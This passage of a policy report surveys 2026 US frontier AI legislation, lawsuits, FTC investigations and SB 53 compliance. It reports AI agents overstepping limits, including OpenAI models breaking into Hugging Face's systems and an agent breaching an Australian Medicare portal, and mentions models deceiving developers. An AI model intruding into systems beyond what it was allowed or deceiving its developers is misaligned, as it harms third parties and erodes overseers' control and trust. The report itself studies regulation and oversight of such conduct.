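Informal approval can also give officials much of the power of a licensing agency without the usual safeguards. A company that agrees under pressure to hold back a model has no formal order to challenge in court. If the White House wrongly lets a dangerous model through, the public may never learn what the reviewers knew. Legal protections such as published rules and judicial review, which Sastry and colleagues wanted for compute controls, would be just as useful here.

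### How the bills in Congress changed during 2026

Congress had passed none of its broad frontier AI bills by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft relied on a voluntary federal testing programme and would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the override could have displaced all three state frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good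 because it would override state laws.

OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July soon affected the debate. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill from that month that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senate negotiators from both parties were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. It would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and that the bill would override state laws.

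Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under existing law.

Three prominent bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

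| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Main rule | Federal approval before release | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal or public use | Outside verification, with no binding federal standards |
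| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of regulation before harm, because a developer would need permission for each advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called in September for independent monitors inside AI companies, arguing that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves.

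### The SAFE AI Act

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline in November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. The bill combines more instruments than the other two. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, and companies that broke the rules would pay civil penalties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the rules as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

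Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule against OpenAI. The rule follows the middle position, in which liability supplements safety rules, and should help most with accidents that a developer can afford to pay for.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities or the inputs to development grow. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight too, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

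Limits on inputs such as training compute are easier to check than limits on capabilities, but they don't account for better training methods. Suppose CAISI let a developer double its training compute each year instead of tripling it. After three years, the developer would use 8 times as much compute as at the start, rather than 27 times. But if better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months, each unit of compute would also achieve about 23 times as much. Effective compute would still have grown about 180-fold, compared with about 610-fold without the limit. A limit on capabilities would account for those better methods, but a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained it.

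Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three but see this delay as its biggest problem. The emergency power would matter a great deal during those 18 months, but the Secretary would have to use it without the standards and embedded evaluators that the bill would eventually provide.

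### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), produced by Obernolte and Trahan, shows how a system of private verifiers could work. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that this total included later modifications, so a developer couldn't avoid coverage by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

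The July bill combined a compute threshold with the kind of company-based rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Its heavier duties depended on the size of the company. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. One that had spent at least $10 billion, and had revenue above $5 billion, would also need an assessment by a government-licensed verifier.

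A verifier would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model that would bring $50 billion of benefits but might cause a $10 trillion disaster would pass if the chance of disaster was below 0.5 percent. A more useful model could pass with a higher risk. Kolt and Sunstein would both object that this test gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes.

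The July text gave verifiers an unusual incentive to report problems. If a model they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, they would lose their licence unless they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. In cyber insurance, by contrast, lawyers often preferred to leave such findings unrecorded. Verifiers might protect themselves by listing every weakness they could imagine, which would give the government little useful information.

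The regulator could raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies from new burdens, but it would also prevent the regulator from extending the bill to models below the thresholds as dangerous abilities became cheaper to develop.

ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objected that the July bill let developers decide whether to release dangerous models. It also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to set up. The revised bill addresses both complaints by letting the government block a model and letting states keep stronger laws. However, it lost its Republican co-sponsor, Obernolte, who is still talking to Trahan but hasn't formally joined the new bill.

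All three bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both houses and can reintroduce them, but President Trump would still have to sign any bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

### Testing existing law

Some groups are trying to use older laws instead of waiting for Congress. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

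California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court forbid an unfair practice. Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under it, so they don't have to put a dollar value on human extinction. But they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court made this easier for nonprofits in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time to fight the practice.

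The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. The doctrine of irreparable harm works best against dangers that are likely and near, and a chief executive who says AI could threaten humanity hasn't admitted that this is likely. California judges can also decline to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy. The companies will probably argue that the legislature has already dealt with frontier AI through SB 53, which requires disclosure but doesn't forbid development. Even a complete victory would bind only the five defendants. Courts are poorly suited to deciding whether an industry should continue, but the case could reveal internal documents about risk.

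CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

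The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. The ban on deception may matter more, because the agency has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deceptive. If it did the same for safety, a company that ignored its own published framework or the Joint Commitment could face a federal case, which would make those voluntary promises partly binding.

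The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that may require regular outside assessments, and it can seek fines if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. A case about past conduct can thus produce a preventive rule for one company.

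### Early evidence on compliance

OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers published frameworks around the time SB 53 took effect. It is harder to establish whether the developers follow them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high-risk, and the group argued that under the company's framework this rating required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

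The dispute shows the weakness of holding companies to rules they write themselves. Companies can keep their promises vague, and those that make precise ones give critics more to use against them. The July FRONTIER Act directed the regulator to write minimum requirements for frameworks, which would reduce the advantage of being vague.

The duty to report incidents also has a large gap. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's July break-in hurt nobody, so the company would have had to report it only if it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The July FRONTIER Act dropped the injury requirement. Ziosi also concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

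Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June 2026 and that the government didn't learn of it until September. California's 15-day reporting deadline would have helped only if the breach met the law's definition of a reportable incident, and the report would have gone to California rather than to the Australian government.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, without identifying the companies. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because the law may not require companies to report many of their incidents. Fortune reported that OpenAI had voluntarily published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, and many of these may be incidents of that kind.
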